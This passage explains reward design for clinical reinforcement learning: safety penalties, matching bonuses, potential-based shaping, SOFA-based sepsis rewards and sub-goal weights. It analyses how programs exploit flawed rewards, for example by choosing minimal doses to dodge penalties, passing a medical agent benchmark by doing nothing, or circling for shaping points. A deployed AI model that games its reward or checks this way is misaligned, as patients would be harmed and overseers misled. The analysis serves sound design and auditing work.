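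The retrained program still recommended 88% as many unsafe decisions as clinicians had made. With survival at +100 and death at −100, a penalty of 30 is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival, so the program will recommend an unsafe decision whenever the estimated survival gain is larger than that. The average penalty may also have been below 30. The original program sorted patients into 750 groups, and if the new one did the same, a group could include patients both above and below a blood pressure limit. If only a fifth of the cases used to estimate an action's value counted as unsafe, the average penalty would be 6 points. A mask that checked each patient's actual measurements would have reduced unsafe recommendations to zero.

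But hard rules based on these definitions might have been a mistake too. Clinicians left low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of the recorded cases, although the University of York's account describes the chosen scenarios as "unquestionably dangerous". They did so more often when patients had low organ failure scores and low lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They also acknowledge that the data probably include some dying patients, that there is no clear threshold for low or high blood pressure, and that central venous pressure is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs. A ban on the maximum vasopressor dose at high blood pressure is the best candidate for a hard rule, because clinicians rarely gave that dose to such patients and can name exceptions, such as certain brain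 injuries.

The retrained program recommended more low doses of vasopressor, which Festor and colleagues suggest may have been to correct untreated low pressure. A low dose is also the smallest change that avoids the first penalty, and a mask would leave the same loophole, because giving any vasopressor takes the decision outside the definition.

The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues describe this as a slight loss and point out that a lower value was expected because the new reward includes penalties. Those penalties also mean that the two values don't show whether the change affected survival. Evaluating both policies on survival alone would be more informative. The study also did not compare patient outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions, so its main finding is that the retrained policy follows the four definitions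 somewhat more closely.

### A bonus for the expected intervention

A designer can use a mask and still steer the remaining choices with a reward. Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*. Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Their program recommends one of nine next steps to care coordinators and community health workers, who visit patients with both medical and social problems. The steps include help with a chronic disease, food or housing, and watchful waiting. They trained the program on the records of patients in Virginia and Washington.

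The mask removes interventions that violate clinical constraints or don't suit the patient's current state. The reward penalises emergency visits and hospital admissions, and increases when a calculated risk score falls. It also includes an "intervention matching bonus" when the intervention fits the patient's primary risk domain, such as medical, behavioural or social.

That bonus rewards an action whether or not the patient benefits. Consider a woman with diabetes who can't afford enough food, and whose primary risk domain is medical. Suppose food assistance would lower her risk of an emergency visit or admission from 50% to 38%, while help with her diabetes would lower it to 44%. If each event subtracts 10 points, food assistance has an expected reward 0.6 points higher. A matching bonus of 1 point for the diabetes help would make the program recommend that instead.

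The bonus works like a soft rule to address the main problem first. That may be a reasonable default for an inexperienced health worker, but a program that follows it has not learned anything about the patient. The program recommended chronic disease support more often than the care teams had (54% vs. 36% of recommendations) and food assistance less often (1% vs. 9%). Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues attribute these differences to patterns the program learned. If most patients' primary domain was medical, the bonus could explain part of the shift. Retraining the program without the bonus would show how much of the shift it caused.

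In the researchers' simulation, following the program's recommendations reduced the share of patients with an acute event from 58% to 46%. The simulation relies on a model trained to predict how patients respond to each intervention, but the model had almost no data on support for substance use. That intervention made up less than 0.1% of the teams' recorded choices but 26% of the program's recommendations. The researchers chose a learning method called SARSA partly because they expected it to stay close to established practice, and here it clearly did not. The mask could not prevent this because support for substance use isn't dangerous. The researchers, who all work for the vendor, Waymark, say a randomised trial would provide stronger evidence.

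### When following the protocol is the goal

In some tasks, the program should follow the protocol rather than try to improve on it. For example, a hospital may have decided that potassium below 3.5 mEq/L calls for a replacement dose, and want a program to look up the value, apply the threshold and place the order. The threshold then belongs in the reward, because applying it correctly is the task. The clinicians who wrote the protocol should decide whether 3.5 is the right threshold.

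MedAgentBench gives language models tasks of this kind, using records from about 100 real, anonymised patients. Mantravadi and colleagues audited 600 of its tasks by running a program that finished each one immediately, without looking at the records. The program passed 41.7% of them because many patients needed no intervention. In four types of task, 70% to 97% of cases required no action. The team also trained a model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, and within 200 steps it passed none of the cases that required an order.

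A penalty for inaction would not have solved this on its own. The reward that Mantravadi and colleagues describe has these terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program passes the task | +1.0 |
| It places the right type of order, or gives it the right structure | +0.10 or +0.25 |
| It places an order when none is needed | −0.15 |
| It finishes without looking anything up | −0.20 |

With these values, finishing immediately would still have earned an average of about 0.22 per task on the original set. A program could also have avoided the penalty by looking up any value and then finishing. Changing the mixture of tasks was more effective. Mantravadi and colleagues removed tasks so that, within each type, those requiring no action did not outnumber the rest. Of the 508 tasks that remain, 463 require action. Doing nothing now passes 8.9% of tasks and earns an average of about −0.11.

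This repair creates a milder bias in the other direction, because 91% of the tasks now call for an order. A model trained on them gets much more practice at placing orders than at recognising patients who need none. Reporting separate pass rates for the two situations helps reveal such a bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was not trained on the repaired set, passed 77.3% of the cases that required action and 93.3% of those that did not.

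The audit also found errors in the code that checks the answers. One check used the computer's current date instead of a date that fits the records, so it misclassified 4 of 30 cases. Others rejected clinically correct orders because of formatting requirements that weren't in the instructions. Because of errors like these, the reward can enforce something different from the protocol even when everyone agrees on the protocol.

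Removing the shortcut did not make reinforcement learning work well. Qwen3-8B, a small model, passed 16.6% of the test tasks before training and 18.2% after reinforcement learning. It passed 34.1% when it learned from worked examples. Mantravadi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to tasks in which the model never succeeded, which left it no successes to learn from. Other tasks require an exact code for a drug or service, and the reward indicates that a code is wrong but gives no hint of the right one.

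The worked examples came from an ordinary program with the protocols written into it. The program passed 354 of the 401 training tasks (88%), though it had an advantage because its designers knew how the checks worked. Still, when a hospital has already settled the threshold, the dose and the code, a designer can write them into the program and doesn't need to use a reward to teach them to a model.

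## Writing intermediate rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Often nobody knows the best treatment in advance, so a designer may want to use intermediate rewards only to help the program learn, and still judge policies by the final outcome. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to write such rewards.

The designer first gives every state *s* a score, Φ(*s*), called its potential. A higher potential means that the patient seems closer to a good outcome, so Φ might be the SOFA score with a minus sign. When the patient moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the program receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

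$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the same discount factor that the program applies to all its rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is best with the extra reward if and only if it is best without it. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one, as long as the designer handles the end of the record correctly.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

The proof is easiest to follow along a single record. With three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

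$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Φ(*s*₁) and Φ(*s*₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for a record of *N* steps, where *G* is the ordinary return and *G*′ the return with the extra rewards:

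$$G' = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Φ(*s*₀) depends only on the patient's state before the program makes any decision, so it is the same for every policy. If the potential at the end is zero, the extra rewards change the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

The same argument works from any later point in the record. The Q-value of every action in state *s* falls by Φ(*s*), and subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which is highest. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper, adds that the same subtraction applies to every policy, not only the best one, so a policy that was 2 points short of the best is still 2 points short.

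The potential has to be a function of the state the program uses. Suppose a program sorts patients into groups, as the AI Clinician does, and one group contains patients with SOFA scores of 6 and 10. If Φ is −0.125 times each patient's own score, subtracting it adds 0.75 to the later return of a patient with a score of 6 and 1.25 to that of a patient with a score of 10. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sicker patients, the estimated value of giving it rises by up to 0.5 more than the estimated value of not giving it, regardless of the drug's effect. Calculating the potential from the group's average score avoids this.

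### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

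In Klassen's example, the program loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward followed by a step back then earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the program can keep earning points by going back and forth forever without reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the step back loses those 3 points. The program then loses 2 points over the pair of steps, as it did before the designer added anything.

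Like the first bicycle reward, the reward in the OVISS study of vasopressin has no penalty for lost progress, so it subtracts nothing when lactate or the norepinephrine dose rises again after falling.

Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward that is not a potential difference may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the formal description of the task). Someone can construct a task in which such a reward does damage, but it may be harmless in others. A sepsis reward that is not a potential difference may therefore still produce the right policy, but the theorem does not guarantee it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

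### Discharge, death and the end of the record

The term γᴺΦ(*s*ₙ) in the sum, where *s*ₙ is the last state, depends on how the record ends, which the program's decisions influence. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second ending is better, but the extra reward makes the first worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the program chooses the wrong one whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a record stops.

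For hospital records, this means a potential of zero at both discharge and death, which can look odd. Suppose Φ is −0.125 times the SOFA score, there is no discounting, and two patients both start with a score of 6:

| | Discharged, last score 2 | Dies, last score 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward before the final step | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| Extra reward at the final step | +0.25 | +2.25 |
| Total | +0.75 | +0.75 |

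The program receives more at the final step for the patient who dies because the 2.25 points return what it lost while the patient was getting worse. The total rewards for the two patients therefore differ only by the reward for the final outcome. A clinician who saw only the final step might mistakenly think that the designer had rewarded death.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no extra reward at the final step, but showed in the 2017 paper that this does not work. The two patients would keep their extra rewards of +0.50 and −1.50, and the difference would count in addition to survival.

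The rule also applies when a researcher cuts the record off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* uses data from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis until 48 hours after it, so many records stop while the patient is still in intensive care. The potential would have to be zero at that point, whatever the patient's SOFA score.

### A potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two programs that learn from the same records in the same order. One receives the extra rewards. The other doesn't, but starts with every Q-value in state *s* higher by Φ(*s*). The correction in the second program's Bellman update is

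$$r + \gamma\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\right]$$

Rearranging the terms gives *r* + *F* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the correction in the first program. The two programs make identical changes throughout and assign the highest value to the same treatments.

A potential is therefore a first guess at how well patients in a given state will do. Klassen notes that the best guess would be the value of the state under the best policy, because the program would then have almost nothing left to learn. Designers don't know that value, but they can estimate it. If survival earns +1 and death −1, a patient with a predicted risk of death *p* has an expected outcome of 1 − 2*p*. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues rewarded falls in predicted risk in sepsis, which comes close to using a potential of this kind but lacks the factor γ and a potential of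 zero at the end.

Sub-goals can also supply the guess. One of the tests in the 1999 paper has a program collect numbered flags on a grid in order before it goes to the goal. Klassen gives the potential as

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

where *n* is the number of sub-goals reached and *t* is the estimated number of steps to the goal. With two sub-goals reached, the program has an estimated half of the steps left. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials based on distance or sub-goals can shorten learning substantially. A designer could count the stages of weaning in the same way. If a patient slipped back a stage, the program would lose the reward it had gained for that stage, and if a patient could safely skip one, the potential would not make skipping it a mistake.

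### The 2017 sepsis reward, term by term

At each four-hour step before the last, the reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* is the sum of three terms:

| Event between one step and the next | Reward |
|---|---|
| SOFA score stays the same and is above zero | −0.025 |
| SOFA score changes | −0.125 × change in SOFA |
| Lactate changes | −2 × tanh(change in lactate) |

At the last step, the program receives 15 points if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. The designers tried several sets of constants and chose these to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing the final one. They capped the lactate term because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average change. The function tanh is nearly equal to its input for small changes and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, so lactate can never add or subtract more than 2 points in one step.

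The SOFA term is almost a potential difference. With Φ = −0.125 × SOFA, it equals

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \left[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\right] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets has the form that the theorem requires. The remaining term, (1 − γ)Φ(*s*′), is a small penalty for the patient's current score. With γ = 0.99 and a SOFA score of 10, the penalty is 0.0125 points per step, or about 0.2 points over a 72-hour record. Since survival and death are 30 points apart, 0.2 points is equivalent to a change of 0.7 percentage points in the probability of survival.

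A larger departure comes from the final step, where the program receives ±15 but the last state's potential is not subtracted. Without discounting, ending the record with a SOFA score 4 points lower therefore adds 0.5 to the total reward. To gain that 0.5, the program would choose treatment that lowers the chance of survival by up to 1.7 percentage points.

The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score is not a potential difference. The designers wanted to penalise high scores, but this term subtracts the same amount for a score of 1 as for a score of 20. A patient who stays at 5 for 17 steps loses 0.43 points. A patient who alternates between 5 and 6 avoids this penalty, and the gains and losses from the term for changes in SOFA cancel, so the less stable patient receives a slightly higher reward over those three days.

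### A gain from lactate that ends where it began

The lactate term breaks the rule by a wider margin. Suppose a patient's lactate rises from 2 to 5 mmol/L in one step, then falls by 1 in each of the next three. The rise subtracts 2 × tanh(3) = 1.99 points, and each fall adds 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. After 16 hours, lactate is back at 2 and the program has a net gain of about 2.6 points, as much as it would get from raising the chance of survival by nearly 9 percentage points.

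This constructed example does not come from the paper, and it is unrealistic because doctors can't make a patient's lactate follow such a pattern. The effect also nearly disappears for small changes, because tanh is almost linear near zero. If lactate rises once by 0.6 and then falls three times by 0.2, the gain is only 0.11 points.

The cap can also distort a much more ordinary comparison by scoring a faster recovery below a slower one. If lactate falls from 5 to 2 in a single 4-hour step, the program earns 1.99 points, but it earns 4.57 if the same fall takes three steps, or 12 hours.

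A designer can keep the cap and remove the problem by applying tanh to the lactate level instead of the change. One such potential is Φ = −2 × tanh(lactate/4), where the 4 sets how quickly the curve flattens. It can't change by more than 2 points in a step either. Without discounting, the two versions give these totals:

| Lactate at each step | Cap on the change | Cap on the level |
|---|---|---|
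| 5, 2 | +1.99 | +0.77 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | +4.57 | +0.77 |
| 2, 5, 4, 3, 2 | +2.58 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 2 | −2.58 | 0 |

When the cap applies to the level, only the first and last values matter, and setting the potential to zero at the end would remove the effect of the last value too.

The published term never takes back the points it gives, which is probably a more serious fault in practice than the cycle. When lactate changes gradually, the term adds up to roughly −2 times the total change over the record. A treatment that leaves lactate 1 mmol/L lower after 48 hours therefore earns close to 2 points. If the same treatment reduced survival by 5 percentage points, it would lose only 1.5 points, so the program would still choose it.

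To make the theorem apply to the whole reward, a designer could use Φ = −0.125 × SOFA − 2 × tanh(lactate/4), multiply the next state's potential by γ, set the potential to zero at the last step and drop the penalty for an unchanged score. The program would still learn from SOFA and lactate at every step, but with enough data, its choice of policy would depend only on the final reward of ±15.

### Starting a vasopressor can raise the SOFA score

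The cardiovascular part of SOFA gives 0 to 4 points, partly according to vasopressor dose. A patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg and no vasopressor scores 1. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* notes that norepinephrine at well below 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute is enough for 3 points if it runs for an hour.

Suppose a patient has a mean pressure of 62 mmHg. The doctor starts norepinephrine at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the pressure rises to 75. If nothing else changes, the SOFA score rises by 2, and the 2017 reward subtracts 0.25 points. With the pressure still at 62 and no drug, the reward would have subtracted only 0.025 points, the penalty for an unchanged score. If the doctor then stops the drug too early and the pressure drops back to 62, the score falls by 2 and the reward adds 0.25 points.

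These amounts are small compared with the 30 points between survival and death. Still, the program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* learned to give vasopressors sparingly, which the paper presents as a similarity to doctors' practice. Because the reward discourages starting the drugs, the similarity is weaker evidence that the program learned on its own when patients need them.

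The timing of the penalty depends on how the designer processes the data. If the score for a four-hour window already includes the dose given in that window, the score rises one step earlier. The penalty is then assigned to the previous decision, when the patient was not yet receiving the drug.

With a correctly written potential, the program would get the 0.25 points back when the patient came off the drug or the record ended. The published reward returns nothing for patients who are still on the drug when their records end.

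*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the first revision of the score since 1996. The international group combined expert judgement with data on 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. One aim was to include drugs and devices that were rare or unknown in the 1990s. The new score predicts death in intensive care slightly better than the old one (0.79 compared with 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

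The revision changes how many points vasopressors add to the score. According to *SOFA-2 Update*, a medical newsletter, norepinephrine and epinephrine now count together, and a combined dose below 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute scores 2 points instead of the old 3 or 4. Any dose of another vasopressor also scores 2. ACDIS's *Reviewing SOFA-2*, a guide for hospital documentation specialists, adds that a low dose of norepinephrine or epinephrine with any other vasopressor scores 3. For dopamine given alone, *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1* puts the cut-offs between 2, 3 and 4 points at 20 and 40 micrograms per kilogram per minute, up from 5 and 15.

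The same decisions can therefore earn different rewards under the two versions. In this table, doses are in micrograms per kilogram per minute, the other organs and lactate stay the same, and the constants are those of the 2017 reward:

| Decision | Original points | Reward | SOFA-2 points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start norepinephrine at 0.05; pressure rises from 62 to 75 mmHg | 1 to 3 | −0.25 | 1 to 2 | −0.125 |
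| Raise norepinephrine from 0.05 to 0.15 | 3 to 4 | −0.125 | 2 to 2 | −0.025 |
| Add vasopressin and lower norepinephrine from 0.15 to 0.08 | 4 to 3 | +0.125 | 2 to 3 | −0.125 |

SOFA-2 halves the penalty for starting norepinephrine but does not remove it. In the last row, the reward changes sign between the two versions. The original score doesn't count vasopressin, so replacing part of the norepinephrine with it looks like recovery, while SOFA-2 treats the second drug as a sign of worse failure. Neither version was designed as a reward. Counting the support a patient needs is a sensible way to describe how ill the patient is, but a program that controls the support can change the score directly.

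### How later studies reused the formula

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* based its constants on records from a single database, MIMIC-III, and does not report how the policy changed with other values. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* adopted the same constants and final reward, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its printed formula applies the lactate constant, −2, to the SOFA change as well, so a one-point rise in SOFA would lower the reward by 2 instead of 0.125. This is probably a misprint, because the text also lists the constant −0.125, which the formula would then never use. The study compared its policies on survival alone, with +1 for discharge and −1 for death, so the intermediate rewards did not inflate the results.

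The 2026 study that places language models in a simulated clinical world added its penalty for violating sepsis guidelines to the same formula, and nothing later cancels that penalty.

*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* changed the formula more. It uses two-hour steps over the first 24 hours, subtracts 0.1 for each point of the current SOFA score and 1 for each point of increase, and gives ±25 at the end. As printed, the lactate term subtracts the new lactate value from itself, so it is always zero. This is presumably another misprint, and a researcher who copies the formula would train a program that ignores lactate.

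The penalty for the current SOFA score moves the reward further from a potential-based form. For the patient with low pressure in the example, starting norepinephrine subtracts 2 points at once and another 0.2 at every later step. If the drug runs for the rest of the 24 hours, the total penalty is about 4 points, equivalent to an 8-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. For a patient with a SOFA score of 20 whom no treatment can save, each additional two hours of life subtracts 2 points, so an earlier death gives a higher total reward.

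Despite these penalties, the program would have given vasopressors to 14.1% of patients in the first two hours after the onset of sepsis, compared with the 10.7% who received them. It may have estimated that the drugs' benefits outweighed the penalties. The study does not compare this policy with one trained on survival alone, so it does not show how much the penalties reduced the drugs' use.

Some designers now separate the components. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) base the sepsis reward on a smoothed version of SOFA, penalise vasopressor use in a separate term, and track lactate as a safety measure outside the reward. A separate penalty is not a potential difference either, but a clinician can at least see how heavily the designer penalises the drug and ask why.

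### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the goal unchanged, whether or not the reward for the final outcome is right. If a designer rewards only survival in intensive care, the optimal policy takes no account of deaths on the ward, and adding a correct potential does not change that. A method can also use the form of potential-based shaping without its guarantee, as MEDR does with rewards written by language models.

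In principle, though, potentials offer strong protection against a misleading sub-goal. A potential based on blood pressure would have rewarded the drug 546C88 when it raised pressure, then cancelled that reward by the end of the record. The higher death rate would then have determined the program's choice, provided the program had enough data to detect it.

That condition matters because the theorem compares exact values, and a program trained on hospital records has only estimates. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) states that potential-based shaping was originally meant to influence how much data a program needs. With few records, a program may stop learning far from the best policy, and the potential then affects which policy it ends up with.

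A potential can make the program recommend a treatment that nobody tried. Suppose that in some state doctors always gave a low dose, and 60% of patients survived. With a final reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, and no discounting, the low dose has a Q-value of 3. The high dose never appears in the records, so its Q-value stays at its starting value of 0, and the program correctly prefers the low dose. If the designer gives this state a potential of 5 because the patients' blood pressure is normal, the Q-value of the low dose becomes 3 − 5 = −2, while that of the high dose is still 0. The program then recommends the high dose, for which it has no evidence.

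In a game, an optimistic first guess can be useful because it encourages a program to try new moves, and the program soon learns which ones are bad. Wiewiora notes that guesses that are too low can make a program take extremely long to find the goal. A program learning from hospital records can't test its guesses, so a guess that is too high is more dangerous. A mask that allows only treatments with enough records in a given state would prevent this error.

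A potential can also include a protocol's thresholds. In the earlier weaning illustration, patient A needed 55% oxygen, and extubating now was 3.2 points better than waiting six hours. A single penalty of 5 points for missing the 50% limit made the program wait. Suppose the designer instead gives a potential of 5 to every state in which the patient needs at most 50% oxygen. Without discounting, the program gains 5 points when the patient reaches that level and loses them at the end of the record, regardless of when extubation takes place, so extubating now is still 3.2 points better.

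The 50% threshold can still affect learning. If a patient's oxygen setting moves between 48% and 52%, the program gains or loses 5 points each time the setting crosses the threshold. These swings cancel over a whole record, but they add noise to the estimates for single decisions, and with few records the noise may not average out. A potential that rises gradually as the patient needs less oxygen would cause smaller swings.

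Potentials are unsuitable for rewarding outcomes that matter to patients in their own right. If a designer uses a potential to reward fewer days on the ventilator, the reward won't change which policy is best. For shorter ventilation to count alongside survival, the designer has to include it in the goal and decide how much weight to give it.

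## Weighting sub-goals against the final outcome

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged however heavily the designer weights the potential. Most clinical rewards don't have that form. They add points for sub-goals to points for the outcome and multiply one of the two by a weight:

$$r = w\,r_{\text{sub-goal}} + r_{\text{outcome}}$$

When the sub-goal and the final outcome conflict, the weight *w* determines which one the program optimizes. The sub-goal has no noticeable effect if the weight is too small, and the program optimizes it at the expense of the outcome if the weight is too large.

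### The weight at which the best treatment changes

Suppose treatment A gives a patient an 80% chance of survival and treatment B a 75% chance. If survival scores +100 and death −100, A is worth 60 points on average and B 50. The designer then adds *w* points for each day the patient's oxygen saturation is in range. Patients average 2 such days on A and 6 on B.

| Weight | Total for A | Total for B | Program chooses |
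|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | A |
| 1 | 62 | 56 | A |
| 2 | 64 | 62 | A |
| 3 | 66 | 68 | B |
| 8 | 76 | 98 | B |

The choice changes where the totals are equal:

$$w^* = \frac{60-50}{6-2} = 2.5$$

With exact values, the program chooses A at any weight below 2.5. Above 2.5 it chooses B, which lowers survival by five percentage points. A full policy covers many kinds of patient, and the weight at which the choice switches differs among them, so raising the weight changes the treatment of one group after another.

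The switch point also depends on the length of stay. If both treatments took twice as long, with 4 and 12 days in range, the switch point would fall to 1.25, so a weight of 2 would favour survival in short stays and saturation in long ones.

A weight below the switch point can still do harm when data are limited. Suppose the program estimates survival from 400 patients on each treatment. With no sub-goal, A leads by 10 points, and the program will pick B by mistake less than 5% of the time. A weight of 2 shrinks the lead to 2 points but leaves the uncertainty about survival unchanged. The chance of picking B then rises to about 37%. If A were better on both measures, the same weight would widen the lead and make mistakes less common.

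### Too much weight and too little

A computer game shows how strongly the effect depends on whether the program can collect a reward repeatedly. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, trained a program to play Pacman, in which the player has to eat all the food before a ghost catches it. Winning earned 10 points and losing cost 10. These were the win rates:

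| Added reward | After 1,000 training games | After 2,500 training games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 point per piece of food | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 points per piece of food | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 point per piece of food and 1 per move survived | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The food reward made learning much faster, and multiplying it by ten did little damage because the program could eat each piece only once. The reward for surviving a move had no such limit, so the program learned to keep dodging the ghost instead of eating, until the ghost caught it. A reward for every hour with normal vital signs is similar to the survival reward because a patient can stay in range hour after hour.

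Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, limit the weight of their sub-goal, pain relief, by dividing the pain penalty by the length of stay. Their program, trained on records from 47,144 intensive care stays, recommends hourly doses of opioids and sedatives. The reward subtracts up to *w*ₚ points over the whole stay for reported pain, and *w*ₘ points at the end if the patient dies before or within 30 days after discharge. They trained one policy with *w*ₘ at zero and another with *w*ₘ at ten times *w*ₚ. Without discounting, the second policy's reward would justify at most a 10-percentage-point rise in mortality in exchange for turning constant maximum pain into none.

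Discounting weakens that safeguard. With their γ of 0.99 per hour, a death at the end of a five-day stay lowers the return calculated at the start by about 3.0 times *w*ₚ, while constant maximum pain lowers it by 0.6 times *w*ₚ. For a 20-day stay, death lowers it by 0.08 times *w*ₚ and pain by 0.21 times, so pain outweighs death.

Clinicians' agreement with the pain-only policy correlated positively with mortality (0.119), while their agreement with the joint policy correlated negatively (−0.316). Romero-Hernández and Camara traced the difference to patients with many other illnesses, whom the two policies treated differently. The weight therefore changed the recommended doses for some of the most vulnerable patients. The correlations don't show that the joint policy would save lives, because such patients die more often whatever sedatives they receive.

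Setting the sub-goal's weight to zero also has a drawback, because the policy may withhold treatment far more often than clinicians do. In *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation* (2022), policies trained on the final outcome alone recommended no treatment in 53% or 65% of states, depending on how the researchers combined several trained networks. Clinicians gave no treatment in 28% of states. With intermediate rewards, the policies recommended no treatment much less often. This fits the earlier finding that treatment can look harmful when a program learns from survival alone.

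In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), by contrast, a reward given only at the end produced the strongest policies in a simple test on hypertension and type 2 diabetes. The paper's explanation is that the final outcome is a clear signal that doesn't give too much credit for partial progress. The best weight therefore depends on the task and the data, so a designer can't copy it from another study.

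### Six weights for COVID-19 patients on ventilators

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) started from this uncertainty in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. They used 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients from a database covering 25 Dutch intensive care units, with an average stay of 12.8 days. Each hour, the program uses 158 items about the patient to choose either a range for PEEP and a range for inspired oxygen, or no ventilator.

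The intermediate reward uses two measurements. One is the P/F ratio, the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen the patient breathes. The other is dead space, the part of each breath that doesn't help to remove carbon dioxide. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, the study's appendix, gives these hourly points:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
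| P/F above 300 | +3 |
| P/F below 300 and up by more than 20% | −1 |
| P/F below 300 and down by more than 20% | +1 |
| P/F between 150 and 300, change within 20%, on a ventilator | +1 |
| P/F below 150, change within 20% | −1 |
| Dead space above 3 mL/kg and unchanged, on a ventilator | −2 |
| Dead space at most 3 mL/kg and up by more than 20%, on a ventilator | +1 |
| Dead space at most 3 mL/kg and down by more than 20%, on a ventilator | −1 |

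The program receives the sum of all the lines that apply, multiplied by the weight. ("Within 20%" is the likely meaning of an inequality that makes no sense as printed.) The weight does not affect the points at the end of the record:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Death in intensive care: within 72 hours / 3–7 days / 7–28 days / later | −300 / −200 / −100 / −200 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care: within 72 hours / 3–7 days / 7–14 days / 14–28 days | −300 / −150 / −50 / −10 |
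| Alive after 28 days, left intensive care: within 3 days / 3–7 days / 7–28 days | +150 / +100 / +50 |
| Discharged home | +150 |
| Discharged to external care: admitted from home / admitted from external care | +50 / +10 |

Roggeveen and colleagues would have preferred quality-adjusted life years, but they lacked data from after discharge, so they used length of stay instead. The final reward therefore also involves strong judgements. For example, a death on the ward between days 14 and 28 subtracts only a tenth as much as a death in intensive care between days 7 and 28.

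### Fixed cut-offs in a reward for relative change

The intermediate reward uses the same cut-offs for every patient, at P/F ratios of 300 and 150, a 20% change and 3 mL/kg of dead space. Yet according to the appendix, it focuses on relative changes "rather than fixed targets" so that it can adapt to the patient. For a stable patient on a ventilator, the reward is 3 points an hour with a P/F ratio of 301 and 1 point with a ratio of 299.

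The weight determines how much that small difference matters. Dying in intensive care on day 10 scores −100, while leaving it on day 10 and later going home scores 200 (+50 and +150), a gap of 300 points. Without discounting, the extra 2 points an hour for staying just above the cut-off make up that gap after 150 hours if the weight is 1. With a weight of 0.25 it takes 25 days, about twice the average stay, and with a weight of 8 it takes less than 19 hours.

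Some signs in the first table also look reversed. The printed rule penalises a large rise in the P/F ratio and rewards a large fall, although a rising ratio normally means that the lungs are taking up oxygen better. The two lines for changes in low dead space seem to have the same problem, since less dead space is better. This may be a misprint, or "change" may mean the old value minus the new one, in which case both pairs of lines would make sense. The appendix doesn't define the term, so a researcher who wants to reuse the reward would have to ask for the code. Separately, the printed rule for high dead space waives the 2-point penalty whenever dead space changes, even if it gets worse.

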